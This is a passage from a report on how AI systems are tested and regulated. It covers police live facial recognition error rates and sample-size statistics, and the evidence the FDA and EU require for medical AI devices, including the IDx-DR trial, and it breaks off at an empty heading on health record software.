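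Those two numbers are not directly comparable. The 0.23 points apply to NPL's list of 180,000 images, and Essex uses about 2,000. They also apply to different groups, since far more innocent people than wanted people walk past a camera. By February 2026, Jennings had recorded 76 deployments, about 2.59 million faces, 350 correct alerts and four false ones. At NPL's rates, scaled to the shorter list, a threshold of 51 would have found about seven more wanted people and caused about 66 more false alerts:

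2,586,230 × 0.0023 × (2,000 ÷ 180,000) ≈ 66

On this basis, Taylor's advice holds up well. However, the same method predicts about 50 false alerts at threshold 55, but the force recorded only four. The system may count one person's face several times, which would inflate the total, and NPL's rate depends heavily on one participant. Some false alerts may also have gone unnoticed. On one day listed on its website, the force counted all 16 alerts as correct, although officers made only nine successful interventions. For the rest, the police may have had only the two pictures to judge by.

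Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the first results from 22 deployments, which produced 353,000 attempted matches, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches. The force promised to review its alerts, interventions and outcomes every quarter for differences by age, sex and ethnicity.

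This review can't detect the disparity that Cambridge found, because it leaves out the people on the watchlist the system missed. To check whether the update worked, the force would have to send volunteers past its vans again, with their pictures on a test list. If the system still misses half the people it should recognise, the 57 arrests came from a group of wanted people about twice as large as the police realised.

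### Searches of stored photographs

Police also use face matching after an event, to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with stored custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). With no match threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

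When the right person was not in the database, the software, set to a threshold of 0.8, returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White participants, 4.0% for Asian participants and 5.5% for Black participants, including 9.9% for Black women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches in the test, but the software then found only 87% of Black participants, compared with 91% of White and 98% of Asian participants. In December 2025 the Home Office acknowledged historic bias in the algorithm.

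NPL notes that a false match in this kind of search affects the person in the stored photograph, not the person in the picture police submitted. At least one officer normally reviews the list of candidates, but this check can fail. Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

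### Plans for a new law

At least thirteen forces had used live face matching by March 2026, and the government planned to increase the number of vans to 50. A national test of each algorithm can serve all the forces, but it can't show how well the software works with each force's cameras and watchlists. Research led by the University of Birmingham has called police field trials a "Wild West", and the university's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* describes the main finding as a lack of rigorous oversight.

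The government proposed a remedy on 4 November 2026. It said in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it intends to introduce a statutory framework for face recognition and similar technologies, with "specific powers and obligations" for the bodies that use them. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing watchdogs, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

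In its opening summary of these plans, the government does not mention a duty to test or say who would do the testing. Testing could become one of the new obligations, or the oversight body could require it as a standard, but neither is settled. The body could run tests itself, commission them from a laboratory such as NPL, or only check that police forces had tested their systems. For now, forces have to use the *Bridges* ruling and the College of Policing's guidance to work out what they must test.

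## Deciding how many trials are needed, what counts as a pass and when to test again

A test plan needs a pass mark and a number of trials, and the number of trials depends on the pass mark. A camera that raises no false alerts in 50 trials may be excellent, but one that wrongly flags one visitor in twenty could also get that result by chance. Few testing laws specify how to distinguish these cases.

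### The rule of three

Suppose that a system wrongly flags a share *p* of people who are not on the watchlist, and that *n* such people walk past. If the passes are independent, meaning that the result of one tells the tester nothing about the next, the chance of seeing no false alerts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants the highest *p* that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

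*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no errors in *n* independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a false positive identification rate (FPIR) below 1 in 1,000, the level the College of Policing suggests, a police force would need about 3,000 trials without a false positive. It would need that many for each demographic group it wants to check, or 18,000 for six groups, because results for White men don't show how accurate the system is for Black women.

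One false alert doesn't have to mean failure, but it makes the test longer:

| False alerts seen | Independent passes needed to show an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The tester has to choose a row before testing starts. Somebody who starts with 3,000 passes and adds more whenever there is a false alert will eventually approve some systems that should fail. But the shortest test also fails many good systems. A system with a true false alert rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 passes without a false alert.

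Testers can run fewer trials if they use a longer watchlist, because false alerts rise roughly in proportion to its length. 300 passes without a false alert against a list ten times the normal size give about as much evidence as 3,000 against the normal list.

The rule also helps interpret a reported rate of zero. At threshold 55, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) recorded no false alerts for the 53 Asian women in its test of Corsight's software. They made about 530 walks, so their true rate with the full watchlist could have been as high as 0.57%. The rate for Black women was 0.83%, which is much closer to 0.57% than to zero.

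A count of zero false matches can be informative if there are enough attempts. Essex Police reported none in 353,000 attempts after it resumed deployments. NPL's rates, scaled to the force's shorter list, would have predicted about seven. At those rates, luck alone would produce zero about once in 800 times. The updated software may be better, or the force may have miscounted faces or false alerts.

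### Road deaths

The same formula gives a much larger answer for automated vehicles, because fatal crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles do no worse, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death:

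3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years in the best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take the same cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

The website Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. The objection is right because two deaths in one crash are not independent events, but it changes the result by only 6%.

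Fleets can now be much larger than a hundred cars. Three thousand cars would cover the distance in about five months at the same pace. But by then they would have exposed the public to the risk the test was supposed to measure. The software would probably also have changed during the test, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

For this reason, vehicle regulators combine several kinds of evidence. GlobalSpec, an engineering publication, reports that RAND suggested adding methods such as simulation, mathematical modelling, staged scenarios and pilot studies. Testers on a track can have a dummy child run out from behind a parked van fifty times in a day, while a car in ordinary traffic might drive for years before meeting that situation. But testers can stage only the dangers they have thought of, so they also need to test on real roads.

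Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. Police-reported crashes happen about 190 times per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate below that. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 0.28 crashes per million miles with an airbag inflated in any vehicle, compared with a benchmark of 1.63 for human drivers. These are the company's own figures. Fewer airbag crashes make fewer deaths likely but don't prove it, because a car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare, lethal fault.

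### Why ten walks by one person are not ten trials

In NPL's test, 401 people made 3,988 walks. The walks were not independent, because each person had the same face, height and reference photograph every time, and often the same hat. At threshold 50, all 21 false alerts came from ten people, whereas random chance would have spread them across about twenty.

This can greatly affect the conclusions. At threshold 55, the software's true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 94% for 51 Black men and 86% for 86 White men. The illustrative calculation below, which is not NPL's own analysis, divides the gap between these rates by its standard error, the typical size of the variation due to chance. The result is called *z*, and a value beyond about 2 is by convention statistically significant.

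*z* = (0.94 − 0.86) ÷ √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ *n*₁ + 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ *n*₂)

| What the tester counts | Sample sizes | *z* | Conventional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as if each had walked once | 51 and 86 | 1.6 | Not significant |
| People, using the spread of their personal averages | 51 and 86 | 3.1 | Significant |
| Walks, as if all ten were independent | 510 and 860 | 5 | Overwhelming |

Counting every walk separately exaggerates the evidence, while counting each person as one walk leaves out the information from their other nine. The middle row is the best of the three. It uses the standard errors NPL calculated from each participant's own rate, which were 1.4 percentage points for Black men and 2.1 for White men.

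Statisticians call the cost of repeated trials the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of walks per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's results) to 1 (identical). For TPIR, NPL's overall standard error was 0.9 points, whereas 3,988 independent walks would have given about 0.5. This implies a design effect of about 3.4 and a *ρ* of about 0.27. Ten walks by one volunteer gave about as much information as three independent walks, and twenty would give only as much as 3.3. A tester with money left over should spend it on recruiting more people, not on more walks per person.

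The design effect for false alerts was about four, although this estimate rests on only seven alerts. If it is right, the test would need about 12,000 walks by 1,200 people, rather than the 3,000 walks given by the rule of three.

Testers can also work out beforehand how many people they need to detect a gap of a given size. They normally aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real. For 94% against 86%, with one pass per person:

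*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.86 × 0.14) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 217 people in each group

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With ten walks each and the spread NPL observed, about 60 people per group would be enough. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people. The overall gap between Black and White participants was 3.2 points, and detecting it reliably would take about 480 people in each group, even with ten walks each, whereas NPL's groups had 111 and 168 people.

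### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

NPL found no significant difference in TPIR at threshold 55 when it compared all six ethnicity and gender groups at once. The *p*-value was 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce at least that much variation 15% of the time. Such a test can miss one large gap among several small ones. A comparison of Black and White men alone gives a *p*-value of about 0.002.

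Picking out the widest gap after seeing the results is unfair, because six groups form fifteen pairs and one of them may look striking by chance. A strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by fifteen, which gives 0.003. The gap is still narrowly significant at that threshold, but it may have a cause other than ethnicity, such as the uneven attendance across sites.

Running many tests creates the opposite danger, a false alarm. NPL ran eight significance tests at this threshold, covering gender, ethnicity, the two combined, and age, for each of the two error rates. If the eight tests were independent and the system perfectly fair, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in three. NPL acknowledged this but did not correct for it, noting that stricter tests miss more real differences.

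Reporting a range is more useful than giving a verdict. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and White participants runs from about −1 to +7 points, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with a difference that most people would consider important.

To show that two groups have similar rates, the tester should use equivalence testing, which means choosing a tolerable gap in advance, such as five percentage points, and requiring the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within it. NPL's result would fail this test. Washington's 2019 bill would have given vendors an incentive to run small tests. Equivalence testing removes that incentive because a small test produces a wide interval, which causes the vendor to fail.

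NPL's criteria have the same weakness as the bill. Under them, a system is equitable if any statistically significant variation is inconsequential for the people affected, so a test too small to find a significant difference produces a pass. Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) relies on that finding and contrasts it with Cambridge's significant result, although the Cambridge result was only stronger evidence of a difference in the same direction.

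### Fixing the threshold and the pass mark first

Choosing the match threshold after the test allows a tester to determine the result. In NPL's test, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved false alerts but increased missed matches. NEC's software behaved similarly. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that false positives rose at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and that there was a significant imbalance between demographic groups.

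A vendor could truthfully advertise Corsight's software as recognising 94% of people on the watchlist and as raising no false alerts, even though no single setting achieved both. The software recognised 94% at threshold 45 and raised no false alerts at threshold 61 or above, where it recognised fewer than 87%.

Choosing the lowest threshold that gave no false alerts in the test is a subtler mistake, because that threshold fits the 401 people who happened to take part. The next crowd will probably include somebody who scores above it. A tester who needs data to choose a threshold should use one group of volunteers to choose it and a different group to test it.

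The pass mark should cover both error rates at the same threshold, and it should be clear whether it applies to the measured rate or to the upper confidence bound. For example, two false alerts in 4,000 independent passes is a measured rate of 1 in 2,000, which is better than a pass mark of 1 in 1,000. But the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 630, so the test has not shown that the system's true rate meets the mark.

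### Laws that set a number and laws that set none

| Rule | Pass mark | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's digital identity guidelines | At most 1 in 10,000 false matches and 1 in 100 false rejections in one-to-one checks | The service does not conform |
| Virginia's police standard, until July 2026 | At least 98% true positives in NIST's laboratory tests | No state approval |
| College of Policing guidance | FPIR below 1 in 1,000 in most situations | None specified; the figure is advice |
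| Washington's face recognition law | None; the agency must explain how it will handle error rates above 1% | An explanation |
| EU AI Act | Whatever suitable thresholds the vendor sets in advance | The vendor must fix the system before selling it |
| Rite Aid order | None, although evidence must show that outputs are likely to be accurate | Rite Aid may not use the system |

A numerical pass mark makes it harder for an agency to explain away a bad result, but a strict one can be impractical to verify in the field. By the rule of three, a tester needs 30,000 comparisons without a false match to show that the false match rate is below 1 in 10,000. A laboratory can reach that number by comparing stored faces with one another, since 250 photographs form more than 31,000 pairs, although pairs that share a face are not independent. A test at a real entrance would need 30,000 volunteers to try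 to pass as somebody else. The false rejection limit is practical to verify in the field because it needs only about 300 attempts without a false rejection.

Legislators who set a single number for all settings tend to choose one that laboratories can measure. A better law would require a pass mark to be published before each field test, and would require a regulator to approve both the mark and the number of participants. The requirements could then differ between sites without letting the agency decide after the test what counts as a pass.

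### Virginia's 98% standard

From 2022 to 2026, Virginia had a numerical standard for face recognition software used by police. A 2021 act had barred campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. The Virginia General Assembly's *SB741* (2022) then allowed state, local and campus police to use it for listed purposes, such as identifying suspects and missing people, if the software met the standard.

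The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* set a standard for facial recognition software used by the State Police. NIST had to have evaluated the software, and the algorithm had to have achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% "within one or more datasets relevant to the application". It also had to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender, but the section did not define "minimal". A commentary, *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, pointed out that success on a single dataset was enough, and warned that the bill's shortcomings could harm people of colour most.

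The state's purchasing division tightened that part. According to the Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025), every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five datasets of one-to-one comparisons or three datasets of database searches. But the list's heading shows that the search results used a threshold of zero. At that setting, the software always returns its best candidate, so an algorithm could reach 98% and still return a wrong person in every search for someone who was not in the database. The law set no separate limit on false positives.

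A laboratory standard made more sense in Virginia than it would for British camera vans. Virginia law prohibited tracking identified people in public in real time, so police mainly needed to search stored photographs. Even so, a crime scene picture may be of much lower quality than those in NIST's collections. The approved list included two Corsight algorithms, but the company's Apollo 4 would have failed Virginia's 98% mark on NPL's footage, even at threshold 40. The approved versions may differ from the one NPL tested, and NPL used street video instead of stored photographs.

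The standard expired on 1 July 2026. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) records the expiry and lists no new acts with face recognition in their titles. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* again contains the 2021 prohibition for campus police. The expiry should also have restored a similar rule that applied to local police before 2022. The State Police section had no earlier version, so the expiry appears to have removed its pass mark without replacing it with a prohibition.

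The standard had little effect while it lasted. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024, although three of 154 said in a survey that they had used it. Lack of money was the most common reason for not considering the technology. Police in Bristol, a small city, adopted an approved algorithm from Clearview AI in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*.

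### When an old result stops applying

A test result describes one version of the software, used with particular cameras, settings and people. How much of the result still applies after a change depends on what changed.

| Change | Why the old result may fail | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New matching algorithm | Scores may shift, so the old threshold no longer gives the same error rates | Replay recorded walks, then a short live check |
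| New camera, lens or position | Faces arrive at a different size, angle or sharpness | New walks at the site |
| Longer watchlist | False alerts rise with the length of the list | Recalculate FPIR; retest if it approaches the limit |
| Different reference pictures | Side views or old photographs produce different scores | Replay with a sample of the new pictures |
| New population | Groups that the first test barely covered may have higher error rates | New volunteers from those groups |
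| New operators or procedures | Staff may accept more false alerts | Repeat the operator test |

Software updates are the easiest of these changes to miss. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services reported that routine maintenance automatically updated the State Police's algorithm. The force had version RankOne-014 in 2022 and RankOne-015 by 2024. Virginia's purchasing division approved algorithms by version and told police to confirm with the vendor that they were running the approved one. Colorado's exemption applies to the vendor instead, so a new algorithm does not end it.

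Replaying old footage is inexpensive, and it can detect small changes because both versions are tested on the same walks. Suppose that, in 4,000 recorded walks, the new version misses 100 people whom the old one recognised, and recognises 60 whom the old one missed. TPIR has fallen by only one percentage point, a change that two separate field tests of that size could easily miss. But if the update made no real difference, the 160 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split of 100 to 60 would be unlikely (*z* ≈ 3.2, before any allowance for repeated walks).

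A retesting rule for a police force or a shop could read as follows:

1. The approval covers only the software version, camera model, threshold and maximum watchlist size named in the test report.
2. The vendor must announce every update in advance and state whether it affects detection, matching or scoring. The deployer keeps automatic updates off.
3. Before installing an update that does, the deployer's tester replays the recorded walks. If either error rate misses the pass mark, the old version stays in use.
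4. A new camera, site or population requires new walks in the changed conditions before anyone acts on alerts.
5. The deployer repeats the field test every twelve months, even if nobody has reported a change.
6. If the deployer misses a deadline, it switches the system off until it has a valid result.

The yearly test catches gradual changes, such as a dirty lens, a tree that now shades the entrance or a watchlist full of ageing photographs. Urgent security fixes need an exception that allows the replay to be done within days after the fix instead of before it. Medical regulators can approve some planned updates in advance. Vehicle regulators also monitor fleets on the road, but routine monitoring of a camera seldom reveals the matches it missed.

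A vendor that obtained the recordings could tune the next version of its system to the faces in them. The tester should therefore withhold the recordings from the vendor, replace some of them each year, and get the volunteers' consent to reuse them.

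## Medical devices and clinical software

In the United States, a maker's duty to test a medical AI system on patients depends mainly on whether a similar product is already on the market. A new kind of device normally needs clinical evidence, while one that resembles an earlier product can often reach hospitals without any. Software for electronic health records comes under a separate programme, in which developers test their own products in real use. The government scaled back that programme in October 2026.

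### Which devices need clinical evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple items such as eye charts, which a company can sell without notifying the FDA first. Most higher-risk devices take one of three routes to market.

| Route | Which devices | What the vendor must show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III, the highest risk, such as pacemakers | Safety and effectiveness, normally through clinical trials |
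| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, with evidence suited to the risk |
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device, called the predicate |

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. This route does not require a prospective study, in which researchers recruit patients and then try the device on them, so many AI devices go on sale with little or no clinical evaluation. The FDA does sometimes ask for clinical data in a 510(k) application.

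Similarity is also a weak guarantee across a chain of products. If product C resembles B, and B resembled A, C may rest on whatever testing A had years ago. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence spread along such chains because many predicates were not rigorously validated themselves.

The lighter route is defensible for some software. A test on old CT scans from several hospitals can show how accurately a program measures the heart, though not whether doctors notice its mistakes. The lighter route is much harder to defend for a device whose input depends on the person holding the camera.

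### Conditions attached to a type of device

When the FDA authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, it sets conditions for that type, called special controls. Later devices of that type must also meet them, even if they are cleared through the 510(k) route as similar to the first. A 510(k) device can therefore still need clinical evidence.

The rule on retinal diagnostic software, which requires performance testing under "anticipated conditions of use", is an example. The version in the eCFR makes vendors report four measures for each disease:

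- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags. It corresponds to the true positive identification rate in face matching.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the disease whom the software clears.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of cleared patients who really do not have it.

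The vendor must give a confidence interval for each figure. If a patient contributes several images, the vendor may not treat them as independent without a good reason. The vendor must also write a protocol that states how large a technical change has to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The rule sets no minimum number of patients or clinics and no pass mark, and it does not require an outside tester. Vendors settle these points with the FDA case by case.

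Competitors have entered the market under the same rule. In *K200667* (2020), a clearance letter to the company Eyenuk, FDA found its EyeArt software substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker of another product, AEYE-DS, reported three prospective trials of it with over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Prospective trials are unusual for AI devices, so the special controls have probably influenced how vendors test retinal software.

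### How the IDx-DR trial worked

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

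*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that the FDA partly relied on. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The test had five steps.

1. Each practice picked operators from its existing staff. They had to confirm that they had never photographed eyes before, and they received one four-hour training session.
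2. The operator took two photographs of each eye, and the software checked their quality. After three failed attempts, the operator dilated the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times.
3. The software reported that it had detected more than mild disease, that it had not, or that the images were too poor to judge.
4. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patient's eyes, and also scanned the retina.
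5. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's output. Their majority verdict was the ground truth.

This trial comes close to an operational test because the setting, patients and operators were realistic. However, no doctor acted on the results while it was running, and every patient had agreed to take part.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
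|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| Patients with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | Not given |

The software's measured sensitivity and specificity both exceeded their targets. However, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was below the 85% target, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above it. The formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, which it clearly did. For specificity, even the lower end of the interval was above the target.

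Most of the 25 patients whose disease the software missed had milder forms. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists, examining patients directly, found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. A device that misses one case in eight may still find more disease than the eye examination it replaces, which fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had as often as recommended.

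### What the averages leave out

Too few patients have retinopathy for a small trial to measure sensitivity well. Under a rule in the protocol, the trial began partway through to target people with poorly controlled blood sugar. This group included 101 of the 198 patients with disease. If their disease was more advanced than usual, it was also easier to detect, which would raise the measured sensitivity. The analysis corrected specificity, but not sensitivity, for this recruitment.

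The extra recruitment also makes the disease look more common than it was in ordinary practice. Among the 500 patients who joined in the normal way and had complete results, 97 had the disease, or 19.4%. Applying the trial's main figures to 1,000 such patients gives:

194 × 0.872 ≈ 169 correctly flagged, and 25 missed

806 × (1 − 0.907) ≈ 75 wrongly flagged

positive predictive value = 169 ÷ (169 + 75) ≈ 69%

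About three in ten referrals would be unnecessary. A lower specificity is acceptable here than in face matching, because an unnecessary visit to an eye specialist is much less serious than being thrown out of a shop after a false match.

The results also leave out 73 of the 892 patients who finished the procedures. The expert centre had no complete grade for 40 of them, and the software rejected the images of the other 33. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%.

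Of the 265 Black participants, 34 (13%) had no complete result, compared with 34 of 557 White participants (6%). Black patients made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the two groups, but a simple comparison of those shares gives *z* ≈ 3.3, well past the usual threshold for significance. The software may not have caused this difference, since more than half of the exclusions came from missing expert grades, and cataracts made many eyes hard to photograph. Still, the trial's finding that accuracy did not depend on race applies only to patients who had a complete result.

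### Why the clinic result was lower than the laboratory result

The software's sensitivity was 87.2% in the clinics, compared with 97% for an almost identical version on a laboratory set of images. This drop resembles the gap between NEC's results on still photographs and on British streets, but it has a different mix of causes.

Some of the difference between the laboratory and trial results comes from the trial's stricter reference standard. In the laboratory study, experts judged the same flat photographs as the software, so they could not count swelling that the photographs did not show. In the trial, the experts had three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina, so the software could be marked wrong for missing disease outside the area shown in its own images.

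The rest comes from the trial conditions. Clinic staff with four hours' training took poorer photographs than specialists would have, and the trial enrolled patients as they arrived instead of selecting suitable images. Abràmoff and colleagues list all these reasons but do not measure how much each contributed. A tester could separate them by having the experts also grade the photographs the software analyzed. The software's sensitivity against those grades would show how well it reads clinic images, and the difference between the two sets of grades would show how much disease its camera cannot capture.

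### Who designed and paid for the trial

By the simplest definition, the trial was not independent of IDx. The company paid for it. Abràmoff, who founded IDx, and his coauthors designed the trial, and their listed affiliations include the company. The FDA advised them on the targets and statistics.

However, the company could do little to influence the result once the trial had begun. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled, carried out all maintenance, and kept the images and results in escrow until the data were final. A contract research company, Emmes, managed the data and audited the clinics, although Emmes is also among the authors' affiliations. Nobody analysed the results early, and the statisticians could not see the software's outputs during the trial. Washington's law requires none of these precautions when a police department tests its own cameras.

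Before the trial began, its designers could still shape it by choosing whom to exclude. They excluded, among others, people who already had blurred vision or floaters, and these exclusions became part of the approved use. The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over without an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, which matches the people in the trial.

The company used a similar arrangement for a version with a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial that Digital Diagnostics funded at eight primary care sites in 2023. The paper calls the study preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly filed their plan in advance, but it also reports that enrolment began on 3 March and registration followed on 29 March. The delay probably made little difference to a trial that ran until November,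 but a plan filed after the start protects less against changing the targets.

### How common such trials are

Few AI devices have evidence of this quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* surveyed the FDA's public records and found clinical performance studies for about half of the devices at the time of authorisation. A quarter were recorded as having had none. Most of the studies were retrospective, using existing data, and only 2% involved a randomised trial. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and only a quarter covered age groups.

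Retrospective studies of stored images are technology evaluations, so they don't test conditions such as a patient moving or a nurse using the camera for the first time.

According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested on whether they make patients healthier. About 78% of the devices are for radiology. The IDx-DR trial would not count as such a test, because it measured whether the software found disease, not whether patients then got treatment and kept their sight. Requiring outcome trials for every device would be excessive, because doctors already know that early treatment works for conditions like retinopathy. There is more reason to require one for a risk score that only changes how often a nurse visits, since an accurate prediction might not improve patients' health.

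These surveys depend on what vendors disclosed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, for example, used FDA summaries to class validation as none, retrospective or prospective, so a study left out of a summary would count as missing.

Some evidence suggests that the missing studies matter. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that a lack of information about clinical performance was among the strongest predictors of a recall. Few devices had left the market altogether, and most recalls are voluntary corrections. The link does not prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls. A careless vendor may skip the trial and also write faulty software, and customers have more chances to find a fault in a widely used device.

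### Checks on the vendor's evidence

The FDA normally relies on trial data submitted by the vendor rather than running trials itself. FDA staff check the analysis, ask for more information, and can inspect the clinics where the study took place. This process works best when the vendor consults the agency before the trial, as IDx did, because reviewers cannot correct a poor choice of patients afterwards.

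Under the FDA's financial disclosure rules, the vendor must also identify the clinical investigators and declare certain interests:

- payments whose size depends on the result
- a patent or other ownership right in the device
- shares worth more than $50,000 in a publicly traded sponsor, or any stake in a private one
- other payments from the sponsor of more than $25,000

The vendor must identify any investigators it employs, but need not make these declarations for them. None of the interests disqualifies a study. If the FDA doubts the data, it can audit them, ask for another analysis or an independent study, or refuse to rely on the trial. The rules cover the doctors who treat or assess patients in a study, so they are less useful for finding bias in how the vendor's staff designed the study.

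In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. For most devices, the manufacturer can base its clinical evaluation on published studies or data from an equivalent device, but implants and the highest-risk devices normally need a new clinical investigation.

Several rules are meant to limit the influence manufacturers gain by paying the notified bodies that assess them. National authorities monitor these bodies, which may not consult for the companies they assess or tie their assessors' pay to the outcome. A manufacturer cannot apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and must declare any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. This makes a rejection harder to hide, but a manufacturer can still apply first to the body it expects to be least demanding.

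### Duties after the sale

Once a device is on sale in the United States, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, usually within thirty days. Hospitals have reporting duties too. The FDA can order further studies of certain higher-risk devices. European law requires more routine work. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting data on each device, and for most diagnostic software they must write a periodic safety report at least every two years.

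Incident reports are a poor way to find diagnostic errors because missed cases are hard to notice, as they are in face matching. If an eye screening wrongly clears a patient whose sight fails two years later, a doctor may not connect the loss with the screening. A clinic that wants to find such errors has to check cleared patients, for instance by sending a random sample of them to an eye specialist each year.

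In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect declines in accuracy and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no new duty on manufacturers. That December the agency issued final guidance on data from everyday care, such as hospital records. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Updates* (2025), the guidance covers how the agency judges whether such data are good enough to support its decisions. Everyday data can cover far more patients than a trial, but they seldom include an expert assessment of every patient the software cleared.

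Software also changes after the sale. Since late 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a **predetermined change control plan**, a description of future changes that a vendor may make without a new application. The plan has three parts:

1. The vendor describes the planned changes, such as retraining the software on images from another camera.
2. It sets out how it will carry out and test each change, with the data it will use and the result the new version must reach.
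3. It assesses the risks of the changes and how the tests will control them.

Suppose a vendor's plan requires each new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 87% on photographs that clinic staff take of 400 new patients with the disease. A version that reaches only 85% cannot be used. If the plan instead allows tests on old images, the vendor could change the device repeatedly without another field trial, even if the original version had one. The plan's value therefore depends heavily on the tests it requires. A plan cannot cover a change in the device's intended use, such as screening for a different disease.

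### The proposed European reform

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's rules on medical devices. Certificates, which now last at most five years, would have no fixed expiry date, and notified bodies would review devices periodically according to their risk. This would spare manufacturers expensive recertification, but would also remove a fixed deadline for defending their evidence again.

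The Commission also wants to move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to test, do not apply directly. The July 2026 amendments did not move them. The Commission's reform cannot take effect unless the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

### Real world testing of health record software

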